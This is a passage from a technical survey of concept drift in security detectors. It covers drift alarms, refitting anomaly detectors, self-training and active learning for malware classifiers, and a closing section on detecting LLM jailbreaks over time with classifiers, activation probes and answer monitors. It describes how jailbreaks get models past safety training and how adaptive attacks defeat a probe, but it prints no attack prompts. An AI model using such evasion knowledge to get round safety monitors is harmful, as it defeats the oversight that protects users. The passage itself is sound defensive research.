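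The methods designed for drift had weaknesses too. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did little better than chance when only the correlation between features changed, and every method got worse as the researchers added features that did not drift.

### Harmless alarms and silent failures

A drift detector can raise useless alarms even when the drift is real. Souza and colleagues give the example of a system that monitors fish. A statistical test will detect any consistent change in water temperature, but the change may be too small to affect how the fish behave. In a large company, some software is always changing, and with enough data a test will detect almost all of these changes, most of which may not affect the classifier.

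The lack of an alarm doesn't show that a classifier is still accurate. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports a test of monitoring for automated risk decisions in which the labelling rule changed but the inputs did not. None of the label-free measures moved. Such measures cannot detect a change that leaves the inputs the same, so the result is a check on the software rather than new evidence. More often, a monitor raises no alarm because the window is too small or because the few inputs that changed are lost among the many that did not.

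### The choice of window

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl argue in *The Window Dilemma* (2026) that drift detection is "ill-posed", because what looks like drift depends on which inputs one compares. In their example, the mean of a feature rises in small steps from 0 to 10. Splitting the data in the middle gives two halves whose means are only about 5 apart, and each half mixes many distributions. Splitting near the start represents the early data accurately, but the second part mixes almost everything that came later.

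Regular cycles cause a similar problem. If office traffic drops every weekend, comparing one day with the next gives an alarm every Saturday, while comparing whole weeks gives none. Both results are correct, because the first comparison measures change between days and the second measures change between weeks.

Gower-Winter and colleagues add that nobody can normally check an alarm, because real data don't come with a record of when the distribution changed. Each alarm triggers retraining on newer data, which may improve accuracy whether or not there was any drift. The improved accuracy that researchers often cite therefore doesn't by itself show that a drift detector works.

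One comparison covered 22 methods and 11 data streams, including electricity prices, weather and insect flights. A random forest retrained at fixed intervals on all the data so far had a median rank of 3, while the best simple classifiers with drift detectors had a median rank of 9. An adaptive forest with built-in drift detection ranked 2, but it could learn from every label immediately. When both forests had to wait for labels in batches, the retrained one did better on 8 of the 11 streams.

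The type of classifier explains much of this. Among the simple classifiers, one version of D3 did better than resetting at fixed intervals, with a median rank of 9 compared with 12 and 13. More importantly for security, these tests supplied a correct label for every input, which leaves little reason not to retrain constantly. An operator who can get only 200 labels a month has to decide when and where to use them.

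"Ill-posed" also seems too strong for some uses of drift detection. Whether last week's inputs differ from the training data is a clear question, and a statistical test can answer it with a known rate of false alarms. The argument does apply when people take the test's result to show when the world changed or how much accuracy the classifier has lost. Gower-Winter and colleagues say that drift detection isn't pointless but that its current purpose is misplaced.

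### Using alarms to decide what to label

Drift detection is better used to choose which inputs a person should examine. When new inputs appear at −4, the drift detector can't show whether they are attacks or office software, but a classifier trained to separate old inputs from new ones can pick out typical examples of the new ones. An analyst can probably find out which they are by labelling five of those examples.

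Drift detectors can also warn of drift before labels arrive. *What Changed?* (2026) tested a method that uses labels to look for changes in P(Y|X) and inputs alone to look for changes in P(X). When labels arrived promptly, the method detected a change in P(Y|X) after 1,300 inputs. Delaying the labels by 1,000 or 2,000 inputs delayed detection by the same amount, to 2,300 or 3,300 inputs. The delays did not affect detection of changes in P(X).

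Labelling only after an alarm would miss changes like the contractor's. Labelling a random sample of recent inputs can catch those changes, but it is an inefficient way to find rare behaviours. A random sample of 100 inputs has a 63% chance of including at least one example of a behaviour that makes up 1% of inputs, but only about a 10% chance if the behaviour makes up 0.1%. It therefore makes sense to label some inputs that look new and some chosen at random.

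*Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) shows that a small, carefully chosen sample of labels can be enough to detect drift. Its method, CDSeer, groups recent inputs into clusters and asks experts to label a few from each, at most about 1% of the total. It spreads those labels to nearby inputs, trains a second model on them, and raises an alarm when that model disagrees too often with the one in use. On data from the telecoms company Ericsson, CDSeer's alarms were 57% more precise than those of the best earlier method that used some labels, and it needed 99% fewer labels. But spreading labels assumes that neighbouring inputs belong to the same class, and attackers who imitate benign behaviour try to make that assumption false.

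Resetting a threshold reliably takes more labels than noticing that something is wrong. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that return every plausible label for an input instead of just one, and gives a procedure for setting their thresholds from newly labelled data under any drift. With two classes, the procedure needs at least 42 labelled examples of each to ensure, with 95% confidence, that the returned labels include the true one for 90% of each class. With fewer examples, it can ensure this only by returning every label. If attacks are 1% of inputs, finding 42 of them by random sampling takes about 4,200 labels.

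## Updating a detector with few or no new labels

People who say that unsupervised detectors cope better with drift often mean that they are easy to update, not that they stay accurate while frozen. The AnoShift results mostly cover frozen detectors, apart from the distillation experiment on successive years. Someone who updates a detector every month cares more about how accurate it is after each update and how many labels the update needs.

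A density-based detector can be refitted without new attack labels. A supervised classifier can also be updated without labels, by training it on its own predictions. Both methods can learn to treat attacks as normal. A few well-chosen labels often help more than either method.

### Refitting a density-based detector

In the one-dimensional example, benign inputs move from N(0,1) to N(1.5,1) while attacks stay at N(4,1). After this shift, the frozen density-based detector wrongly flags 31% of benign inputs. If the operator refits the detector to recent benign data, it flags everything more than 2 from 1.5, and its false positive rate returns to 4.6%.

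The refitted detector catches 69% of attacks, compared with 98% before the drift, because benign inputs are now closer to the attacks. A supervised classifier retrained on new labels would catch 79% at the same false positive rate. Refitting removes the extra false alarms with few or no new labels, but the detector still catches fewer attacks than the retrained classifier because it has no information about attacks.

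This calculation assumes the recent data are all benign, but raw data from a live system usually contain some unlabeled attacks.

### Attacks in the update data

Suppose 5% of the update data are attacks that closely resemble one another and follow a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 0.2. The other 95% are benign and follow N(0,1). A detector that estimates the density of this mixture accurately gets

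$$\hat p(4) \approx 0.05 \times \frac{0.399}{0.2} \approx 0.10, \qquad \hat p(2) \approx 0.95 \times 0.054 \approx 0.05$$

The updated detector rates an attack at 4 as more normal than a benign input at 2. Before the update, a density threshold of 0.054 caught nearly all of these attacks. At the same threshold, the updated detector misses 73% of them.

If the original threshold flagged only 1% of benign inputs, even fewer attacks would be needed. They would have to make up only about 0.7% of the update data for the centre of their cluster to pass as normal. Attacks that vary more are less of a problem. If their standard deviation were 1 instead of 0.2, attacks making up the same 5% of the update data would give a density of only 0.02 at 4.

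A less flexible detector is less vulnerable to contaminated data. A detector that fits a single normal distribution to the same contaminated data gets a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.31. If it flags the outer 1% of that distribution, it still catches 98% of the attacks, because it can't model them as a separate cluster at 4.

One precaution is to run the old detector on the update data and refit only on the inputs it doesn't flag. A threshold that flags 1% of the original benign data removes the cluster at 4. But if benign data have moved to N(1.5,1), it also removes 14% of them, almost all from the side towards which they moved. A normal distribution fitted to the rest has a mean of 1.24 and is too narrow. Its false positive rate is about 4%, which is lower than the old detector's 14% but still above the 1% target. Repeating the process would bring it closer.

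If benign data instead shift to N(5,1), the old detector discards 99% of them, leaving the operator very little new benign data to learn from. Filtering works only when most of the new benign data still look normal to the old detector.

### OWAD

In *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) present OWAD, a method for updating detectors trained only on benign data. They point out that such a detector can't tell real attacks from benign inputs that have drifted, so someone has to label part of the update data, and OWAD tries to keep that part small.

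OWAD first replaces each input's score with the share of known benign inputs that look less normal than that input, so that scores have a clear meaning. Then it tests whether old and new scores follow the same distribution. If they don't, it searches for a small set of new inputs that, combined with old inputs worth keeping, reproduces the new distribution. Analysts label this set and remove any attacks. Finally, OWAD retrains the detector on the combined set, penalizing changes to the parameters that matter most for old data that still look normal.

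The researchers tested one update on the BGL supercomputer logs, with labels for at most 30% of the recent data. Two test periods after the update, the frozen detector raised 6,585 false alarms and missed 39 anomalies, while the updated one raised 2,519 and missed 35. The updated detector's F1 score was 0.65, compared with 0.42 for the frozen one. Ordinary retraining with the same number of labels, assigned to inputs near the threshold, raised the score only to 0.43.

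On the Kyoto traffic used in AnoShift, OWAD's advantage over ordinary retraining was smaller. Two years after the update, ROC-AUC was 75% with OWAD and 72% with retraining. The reported gain implies that the frozen detector scored about 53%. Han and colleagues judge that labels for 10% of the recent traffic, or 5,000 flows a year, are enough. Some of the paper's figures conflict, including OWAD's F1 score in the first test period on the logs, which appears as both 0.82 and 0.89.

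The researchers also tested OWAD on 18 weeks of logs from a Chinese power company's control systems. One device's detector raised 68 false alarms in week 1 and 3,071 in week 9, after a system update changed the order in which services started. The researchers updated the detector in week 9, and in week 18 it raised 98 false alarms, compared with 3,103 for the detector they hadn't updated. For one of the devices, OWAD selected about 200 log entries, which took an operator half an hour to label and explain. Nobody knew which real anomalies the logs contained, so the trial can't show whether the updated detectors missed more of them.

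### RTTAD

A more recent method, RTTAD, needs no labels for the new data. In *When Normality Shifts*, Huang, Qiao and colleagues (2026) train a kind of autoencoder on normal data, then update it on the unlabelled test data before it gives its final scores. RTTAD selects the test inputs it rates as most clearly normal or most clearly anomalous, and learns to reconstruct the normal group better and the anomalous group worse. It also moves its internal representations of the normal group closer to those of the most similar known normal inputs, and moves those of the anomalous group further away.

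The researchers tested it on 15 small datasets, mainly medical. To create a shift, they grouped the normal inputs of each dataset into clusters and trained only on part of the largest one. The rest of that cluster, the other clusters and all the anomalies went into the test set.

| Version of RTTAD | Average ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| No update on test data | 78.3% |
| Full method | 84.1% |
| Update that doesn't retain the earlier normal patterns | 65.9% |
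| Update without the comparison to known normal inputs | 64.3% |

The full update improved ROC-AUC on 13 datasets and lowered it on one, though a single dataset of handwritten digits accounted for over a third of the total gain. Updating without either of the two safeguards was much worse than not updating the detector.

Huang and colleagues also checked the labels that RTTAD gave to inputs from four datasets. On the handwritten digits, only 7% of the inputs it selected as anomalies in the first round were anomalies, and none were in the next three. RTTAD still improved on this dataset, perhaps because nearly all the inputs it selected as normal were normal. The researchers conclude that wrong labels do not cause lasting damage, but four rounds on four datasets are weak evidence for this.

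RTTAD avoids labels, but it needs a whole batch of test data before it can produce final scores, and it needs the share of anomalies in that batch to turn the scores into alarms. Its clustering also creates new groups of normal data all at once, so the results don't show what happens when an operator updates the detector month after month.

### How self-training follows gradual drift

In self-training, a classifier labels recent data and retrains on those labels, often called pseudo-labels. Many versions keep only the most confident predictions.

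In the earlier example, benign inputs and attacks both move up by 0.25 a month. This time the detector is a simple classifier that puts its threshold halfway between the average benign input and the average attack. After one month, the old threshold of 2 still labels 97% of inputs correctly. Retraining on the labels it assigns moves the threshold to 2.19, close to the best value of 2.25. If the operator repeats this every month, the threshold reaches 4.93 after a year, when the best value is 5. The error rate is still about 2.3%, as it was at the start.

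Now suppose the attacks jump from 4 to −4 and benign inputs stay at 0. The old threshold labels all the attacks benign and 2.3% of benign inputs malicious. Training on these labels moves the threshold to 0.16, and repeating the process on the same data moves it to −0.95 and eventually to about −2. The threshold then separates the two groups, but the classifier has their labels reversed, so it flags 98% of benign inputs and misses 98% of attacks. The frozen classifier also missed the attacks, but it flagged only 2.3% of benign inputs.

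Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, studied this difference in theory and in experiments. In one experiment, they trained a neural network to classify US high-school portraits by gender, using 2,000 labelled photos from 1905 to 1935, and tested it on 2,000 from 1969 to 1973. Another experiment used handwritten digits. The labelled digits were rotated by up to 5 degrees and the test digits by 55 to 60. The table gives accuracy on the test data.

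| Method | Portraits | Rotated digits |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 75% | 32% |
| Self-training on the final period only | 77% | 33% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data at once | 79% | 38% |
| Self-training one period at a time | 84% | 88% |

Most of the benefit on the digits came from following the rotation in order. Pooling the unlabelled data from the intermediate periods helped little.

The theory explains why small steps help. Suppose a linear classifier separates the classes with a margin, meaning a gap between the boundary and the nearest inputs. If every input moves by less than that margin, the classifier still labels all of them correctly, and training on those labels restores the margin. When the classifier starts with some errors, the bound for one step is

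$$L_{\text{new}} \le \frac{2}{1-\rho R}\,L_{\text{old}} + \alpha^* + \text{sampling error}$$

Here L is a loss between 0 and 1 that also penalizes inputs too close to the boundary. The margin is 1/R, ρ is the furthest any input has to move, and α* is the lowest loss any allowed classifier could reach on the new data. The sampling error shrinks as unlabelled data grows.

The factor in front of the old loss is at least 2, so the bound at least doubles at every step. If inputs move by half the margin, the factor is 4. Kumar and colleagues construct cases in which the loss itself, and not only the bound, grows exponentially. An initial loss of 1% can then reach 50% after 14 steps, even with unlimited unlabelled data. They also prove a better result for an idealized case with two round normal distributions, where a classifier that starts close to the best one can follow small shifts without accumulating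 errors.

Self-training also needs regularization, which discourages overly complex or extreme models. The classifier's own predictions serve as its new labels, so it already fits them perfectly, and training on them without regularization changes it little. On the rotated digits, accuracy fell to 46% without regularization.

"Gradual" here means that the examples themselves change in small steps, not just the mix of old and new examples. In another experiment, the researchers slowly replaced upright digits with strongly rotated ones, with no intermediate angles. Self-training one period at a time then reached only 34%, about the same as self-training directly on the final data. A new malware family may enter the data in a similar way, with its share growing from zero while other families stay the same. The theory also assumes that each class's share stays constant, which was not true of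 spam when McColo shut down.

### When wrong labels reinforce themselves

*DroidEvolver* (2019) presented an Android malware detector that could update itself with "neither retraining nor true labels". It combined several linear models and used their predictions as labels. Kan and others re-examined it in 2021 and found that its performance suddenly collapsed when the data contained a realistic share of malware, as Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) describe in *ADAPT*. The detector trained on its own mistakes, became more confident in them and made more of them. Kan and others called this self-poisoning. Their improved version, DroidEvolver++, also deteriorated quickly without true labels.

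Alam and colleagues designed ADAPT to limit this problem by requiring different levels of confidence for the two labels. In one of their Android tests, ADAPT used an app as a benign example only if its probability of being benign was at least about 96–98%, but a 63–70% probability of being malicious was enough for a malicious example. They reasoned that malware developers often disguise their apps as benign, while developers of benign apps have no reason to make theirs look malicious. ADAPT adjusts these thresholds as the model's average confidence changes. It also trains on altered and blended copies of the apps, which makes the model less overconfident.

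The table gives F1 scores for ADAPT and other methods on five datasets. The models were tested on data in time order and updated periodically. All columns except the one for DroidEvolver++ show results with XGBoost.

| Data | Frozen | DroidEvolver++ | ADAPT | Retrained with all correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android, 2019–2021 | 0.449 | 0.347 | 0.571 | 0.683 |
| Android, 2012–2018 | 0.665 | 0.423 | 0.732 | 0.855 |
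| Windows (BODMAS) | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Windows (EMBER) | 0.923 | 0.769 | 0.935 | 0.931 |
| PDF | 0.979 | 0.608 | 0.986 | 0.992 |

DroidEvolver++ did worse than the frozen classifier on every dataset. Another self-training method, an adaptive random forest, flagged 92% of benign files in EMBER. ADAPT improved on the frozen classifier every time, but in one Android case it closed only about half of the gap to retraining with correct labels, and in the other only about a third.

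ADAPT also got worse over time. On the 2012–2018 data, its F1 score was 0.837 in the first year of testing but averaged 0.732 over all five and a half years. It mislabelled more and more benign apps as malware, especially after four years, and its average false positive rate was 2.3%, compared with 1.0% for the frozen classifier.

These results depend partly on later labels. For the two Android datasets, Alam and colleagues chose the settings using labelled apps from the six months after the training period, about 11,000 in one dataset and 15,000 in the other. The EMBER result depends less on later labels because they reused the settings from BODMAS.

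Other researchers try to make more use of the unlabelled data. Li and Bertino (*LFreeDA*, 2025) object that ordinary self-training labels new data with a model that was not trained on them. Roh, Kaya and colleagues (*MADCAT*, 2025) update part of a malware detector on a small, balanced subset of new data, using a training task that doesn't need labels. Choosing a balanced subset still requires at least a guess about which files are malicious.

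### Choosing which inputs to label

Active learning selects a small number of inputs to label, choosing those that should improve the classifier most. These are usually the inputs the classifier is least certain about. Chen and colleagues developed a different measure of uncertainty for their Android classifier.

One method trains a neural network to place similar apps close together. Members of the same malware family should be very close, members of different families fairly close, and benign and malicious apps far apart. This is meant to place a new family nearer to known malware than to benign apps. To measure uncertainty, the method assumes that the classifier's prediction is correct and checks how well the app then fits its neighbours. An app that lies between benign and malicious neighbours fits badly under either label, so it goes to an analyst.

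The table shows the share of malware missed at different labeling budgets. The baseline, which was usually the best of the simpler methods, is a linear classifier updated with labels for its least certain predictions.

| Labels per month | Chen's method, 2012–2018 data | Linear classifier, 2012–2018 data | Chen's method, 2019–2021 data | Linear classifier, 2019–2021 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.2% | 16.9% | 27.7% | 48.8% |
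| 100 | 13.7% | 15.4% | 27.4% | 43.1% |
| 200 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 27.7% | 40.3% |
| 400 | 7.8% | 12.9% | 21.5% | 34.7% |

The first few labels help by far the most. On the older data, the frozen classifier missed 38% of malware. Labeling 50 apps a month, just over 1% of the apps, lowered that to 15%, and labeling another 350 a month lowered it by only 7 more points.

On the older data, Chen and colleagues' method gets an F1 score of 0.89 with 50 labels a month, while the best earlier method needs 400. They correctly call this an eightfold reduction in labelling effort, but the linear classifier already scored 0.88 with 50 labels, so most of the saving comes from how little the extra 350 labels improved the score. The advantage is larger on the newer data, where their method scored 0.80 with 50 labels and no earlier method exceeded 0.77 with 400.

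Alam and colleagues later repeated the comparison with 50 labels a month and duplicate apps removed. XGBoost with ordinary uncertainty sampling beat Chen's method on both datasets, scoring 0.81 to 0.69 on the newer one.

Uncertainty sampling would still miss attacks like those at −4, which the classifier confidently labels benign. *ALPHA* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from OWAD's, addresses this by using a density estimate to choose what to label. It clusters apps from regions where training data are rare and selects the centre of each cluster for labelling. It uses the remaining labels on apps whose classification is unstable, then gives more weight to training apps that resemble the current data. ALPHA's F1 scores were 15% to 23% higher than those of uncertainty-based sampling, with larger gains on the dataset that drifted more.

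Like drift alarms, density estimates may be more useful for choosing which apps to label than for flagging attacks directly, because an unusual but harmless app then uses up only one label.

*Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection* argues that ordinary retraining makes poor use of a few new labels, because the model keeps relying on features that worked for old malware but are absent from new malware. Its method looks for features that are useful for detecting both.

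### Rejecting uncertain inputs

A detector can also pass an input to an expert instead of classifying it. Transcend and its successor Transcendent do this for malware classifiers by comparing each new input with earlier examples of the predicted class. One of their measures, credibility, is essentially the share of those examples that fit the class no better than the new input does. If credibility is too low, the system rejects the prediction.

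In the one-dimensional example, suppose the system measures fit by distance from the class average. The classifier labels an attack at −4 benign, but only about 0.006% of benign training inputs lie that far from their average, so the system rejects the prediction. A system using an ordinary confidence score would have accepted it. The choice of measure is crucial, because a system that used distance from the decision boundary instead would treat −4 as an exceptionally good benign example and accept the prediction.

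Rejection also misses drift that moves inputs into regions the training data already cover. If benign data move to N(1.5,1), nearly all the benign inputs that the classifier wrongly flags are close enough to known attacks to pass a 1% credibility threshold, so the system accepts the wrong predictions.

Analysts still have to examine the inputs a system rejects. If it rejects 5% of 4,000 apps a month, that is 200 apps, as many as the larger budgets for active learning allow. The rejected inputs may also not be the best ones to learn from. Han and colleagues adapted Transcendent to detectors trained only on benign data and used it to choose which BGL logs to label. In the first test period, it lowered false alarms from 2,404 to 1,508 but raised missed anomalies from 135 to 552. With the same budget, OWAD produced 1,491 false alarms and missed 120 anomalies.

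### Accuracy for each label

Alam and colleagues tested the same type of classifier with and without new labels, so their results show most directly how much those labels help. The table gives F1 scores for XGBoost on the two Android datasets.

| Update | New labels per month | 2019–2021 | 2012–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.449 | 0.665 |
| ADAPT | 0 | 0.571 | 0.732 |
| Random apps labelled | 50 | 0.625 | 0.792 |
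| Least certain apps labelled | 50 | 0.813 | 0.887 |
| Least certain apps labelled, plus ADAPT | 50 | 0.817 | 0.894 |

Most of the benefit of new labels comes from choosing the right apps to label. On the newer data, labeling 50 random apps a month beat label-free ADAPT by 5 points, while labeling 50 well-chosen apps beat it by 24. Adding ADAPT to active learning raised F1 by less than a point. On the older data, it reduced the share of missed malware from 15.8% to 9.6%, but the false positive rate rose from 0.4% to 0.8%.

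The gap between the rows with and without labels is less certain than the differences among the rows with labels. On the newer data, XGBoost scored 0.813 with 50 well-chosen labels a month, compared with 0.683 in the earlier experiment with every correct label. More labels should not make a classifier that much worse, so the two experiments probably differed in other ways. The researchers searched for new settings in the active-learning experiment, which may explain some of the difference.

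No equally direct comparison exists for density-based detectors. OWAD's tests use different data and count labels as a share of each update, and RTTAD's tests don't include a version with a few labels. OWAD's suggested 5,000 labels a year for network traffic is more than eight times a budget of 50 a month (600 a year). But a traffic record may be much quicker to label than an app, and the two tasks are not equally hard.

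The active-learning results also assume that labels are correct and arrive before the next monthly update. Chen and colleagues used VirusTotal verdicts in place of an analyst's labels, and took them years after most of the apps appeared. In practice, an analyst can mislabel a new app, and a backlog can delay the label. Self-training may be most useful during that delay, because its errors have little time to accumulate before true labels correct them.

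## Jailbreak detection over ten months of user prompts

Self-training worked much better on jailbreaks than on Android malware. *JailbreaksOverTime* tested it on ten months of prompts from 2023. A classifier that retrained every week on its own labels did as well as one given a correct human label for every prompt.

Many jailbreaks use wording that gets a language model past its safety training with almost any harmful request, so people share them online. Developers train newer models to refuse the versions they know about, and users look for others. Benign prompts change too as people find new uses for chatbots. Because developers are slow to retrain a large language model, an operator may add a small separate detector that it can update every week.

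### Where the prompts came from

The dataset has about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from late February to late December 2023. About 900 of the jailbreaks are real, dated examples from JailbreakHub, a collection gathered from Reddit, Discord and two prompt-sharing websites. JailbreakHub's labels were unreliable because many of its "jailbreaks" were single-purpose stories or contained no request. The researchers relabelled 2,674 prompts, partly by keyword and partly by hand, and kept about a third.

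The other 3,000 jailbreaks are simulated. JailbreakChat was a website where users voted on jailbreaks, and archived copies show how the votes for 76 of them changed during 2023. For each day, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks at random. About half of the draws favoured the jailbreaks with the most votes, which a newcomer might choose, and the rest favoured those gaining votes fastest, which an experienced user might choose. The researchers then paired almost every jailbreak with a different harmful request, so that a classifier couldn't succeed by memorizing the requests.

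The benign prompts come from WildChat, a log of real chatbot conversations. The researchers ran these prompts through a language model, read the roughly 1,200 that produced an answer flagged as toxic, and found 54 more jailbreaks. They didn't read the others, so some jailbreaks that failed against that model may still be labeled benign.

### A frozen classifier and a self-trained one

The classifier was Llama 3.2, a language model with three billion parameters, fine-tuned on the first month of labelled prompts. Without further training, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Chen and colleagues' Android classifier declined much more.

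At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the frozen classifier missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period. Weekly self-training cut this to 0.3%, and so did weekly retraining with human labels for every prompt. These figures are averages over ten runs.

The researchers also tried versions that need less compute, running each only once. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed at a false positive rate of 1%.

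| Version | Frozen | Self-trained weekly | Retrained weekly on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week of initial labels instead of a month | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Language model a third of the size | 6.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Only a final classification layer trained | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

Human labels worked well every time, but self-training did worse than a frozen classifier in two of the three scaled-down versions. It also did slightly worse in the main version when retraining used only the half of the data the classifier was least certain about. With one week of initial labels, self-training every two months gave no benefit, even at a false positive rate where weekly self-training had helped. Self-training needs an accurate starting classifier and short intervals between retraining, and the main version had both.

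The dataset probably makes self-training look easier than it would be in practice. Its 3,000 draws come from 76 jailbreaks, so each jailbreak appears about 40 times on average, with only the harmful request changed. A classifier that recognizes a few early appearances of a new jailbreak can label them itself and learn to catch the rest. Real users may reword a jailbreak more than this dataset does.

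Nearly all the jailbreaks also come from two collections, and nearly all the benign prompts come from a third. A classifier could partly learn to tell the collections apart, as Drebin did with apps from different markets. Because such differences would persist all year, the drift would look milder than it was.

### A monitor that checks the model's answers

The other detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* is unsupervised. It checks whether a prompt's wording reliably leads a language model to give harmful answers, rather than measuring how unusual the prompt is. It needs no training on labelled jailbreaks, but the researchers used known jailbreaks when designing it, and it relies on OpenAI's moderation service to recognize harmful answers.

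| Detector | Jailbreaks missed at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| PromptGuard, a ready-made classifier from Meta | 13.1% |
| Monitor | 4.1% |
| Frozen classifier | 2.0% |
| Self-trained classifier | 0.2% |

The monitor's 4.1% miss rate covers only jailbreaks that produced a harmful answer. It missed 18.5% of all attempts, a fairer figure to compare with the other rows, though an operator may not mind missing attempts that fail. The paper's introduction misprints 4.1% as the monitor's detection rate, which was 95.9%. PromptGuard is at a disadvantage here because the frozen and self-trained classifiers learned from a month of prompts from the same sources as the test.

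The monitor did much better than the self-trained classifier on two families of computer-generated jailbreaks that were absent from the dataset. Among those that produced harmful answers, it caught 51% of one family and 79% of the other, while the classifier caught 10% and 14%. The unsupervised method coped better with these new attacks because it detects them by what they do, so a density-based detector wouldn't share that advantage.

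The monitor might also find jailbreaks that the classifier misses in ordinary traffic. The paper reports that 57% of the classifier's misses produced a harmful answer and that the monitor caught 75% of those. These percentages could come from as few as seven misses, with the monitor catching three of the four that produced a harmful answer, so they are weak evidence of how well the classifier and monitor would work together elsewhere.

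### Assumptions that may not hold elsewhere

The researchers assume that a prompt's correct label never changes. An operator who starts prohibiting a new kind of content breaks this assumption, as Google did when it reclassified click fraud. They also consider only general-purpose jailbreaks that people wrote by hand and that fit in a single message. Attacks that are spread over a conversation or generated by software could drift much faster.

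In 2023, the attackers in this dataset were trying to get past the chatbots' safety training. None of them were testing prompts against this classifier, so the dataset also doesn't show how attackers would respond to it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives an idea of how much this can matter. It tested a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. The probe blocked 89 of 100 plainly harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack.

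### Supervised classifiers on unfamiliar attacks

Later studies disagree about how well supervised classifiers handle jailbreaks unlike those in their training data. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) withheld five types of human-written jailbreak from training, one at a time. Their classifier, based on the small language model BERT, caught 92% to 100% of each withheld type, compared with 98% of jailbreaks when the training and test data were split at random.

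Three of the five types belong to one broader group, so a classifier trained without one of them had usually seen something similar. The most distinctive type had the lowest detection rate. The researchers assigned most of the type labels with a classifier that was a little over 80% accurate, so some examples of a "withheld" type probably stayed in the training data. Most of their jailbreaks come from JailbreakHub, so their results are less independent of *JailbreaksOverTime* than they look.

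*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used a harder test that withheld entire datasets from training. The 18 datasets contained 105,000 benign prompts, harmful requests, jailbreaks and instructions hidden in material such as emails. A supervised probe on one language model's activations had a ROC-AUC of 99.6% in cross-validation and 91.2% on the withheld datasets. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. At the default threshold, the probe caught 99% of the attacks in one withheld dataset but only 43% in another.

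Fomin also found that a classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. A probe can therefore do well in cross-validation by learning which datasets are malicious. The drop comes from a change in source, not date, so it doesn't measure how fast a detector degrades over time. But it suggests that the low miss rates in *JailbreaksOverTime* depend on training and test prompts coming from the same sources.

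### Unsupervised detectors built on activations

If jailbreaks leave unusual traces in a model's activations, a density-based detector might catch new ones without any labelled jailbreaks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, built such a detector, MTK. It keeps a set of reference prompts, half benign and half plainly harmful. A language model processes a prompt in successive layers, and at each layer MTK sorts the references by their distance from the new prompt. It then calculates the average rank of the k nearest benign ones:

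$$r = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j$$

Here m_j is the number of harmful references that lie closer to the prompt than its j-th nearest benign reference. If k is 2 and the two nearest references are both benign, r is 1.5. If the three nearest are harmful and the next two are benign, r is 4.5. An isolation forest fitted to benign prompts then flags any prompt whose sequence of ranks across the layers is unusual.

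Zhang and colleagues reported a mean ROC-AUC of 94% over ten kinds of jailbreak on the language model Llama 2, and a detection rate of 95% at a false positive rate of 5%. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with twelve attack families and found similar detection when they also set the threshold on curated benign instructions. But at that threshold, MTK flagged 24% of benign prompts from real chatbot users. Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false positive rate back to 5% but reduced average detection to 57%.

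A supervised probe had the same problem. With thresholds meant to flag 5% of benign prompts, the probe flagged 12% to 20% of real users' prompts and MTK flagged 12% to 27%, depending on the language model. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a probe threshold meant to block 1% of benign prompts blocked 26% of those from another collection. Training a detector on attacks gives little protection when the benign data change.

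Tehabsim and colleagues trained their probe on the same 1,600 prompts that MTK used as references. None of these prompts came from the twelve attack families in the test. The table gives the average detection rate over those families, with thresholds set on real users' prompts.

| Language model | MTK, 1% false positives | Supervised probe, 1% | MTK, 5% false positives | Supervised probe, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
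| Llama 2 | 12.5% | 36.3% | 57.0% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 | 17.4% | 41.6% | 74.2% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.0% | 28.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 36.9% | 18.8% | 55.4% | 40.3% |
| Mean | 20.7% | 31.3% | 61.9% | 57.4% |

The supervised probe did better on three of the four models at the strict threshold, and MTK did better on three of the four at the looser one. MTK's lead on Vicuna at the strict threshold may partly reflect a higher false-positive rate, since it flagged 2.0% of benign prompts there and the probe flagged 1.2%. As in Zaro's tests on network traffic, the results look better when measured by ROC-AUC, on which MTK scored 91% to 96%.

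The two kinds of detector performed more similarly here than in any of the other security tests, possibly because the probe's training data contained no jailbreaks. An operator would normally also train a supervised detector on known jailbreaks. Fomin found that a supervised probe was about 6 points more accurate on withheld datasets than a method based on Mahalanobis distance.

MTK's results also depend heavily on its harmful references. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced a quarter of these references with prompts resembling one attack family. On Llama 3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the chosen family from 44% to 32% and of the others from 47% to 10%. Because MTK is so sensitive to its examples of harmful prompts, it still depends on what people already know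 about attacks.

Perplexity, the most literal density-based detector in the comparison, measures how improbable a text is under a language model. It caught every prompt from one attack family on three of the four models, even at the strict threshold. Its average detection rate over all twelve families was only 9% to 17%, with a ROC-AUC between 52% and 60%, so for most jailbreaks it was not much better than guessing. Many jailbreaks are written in fluent text, so their wording is not improbable.

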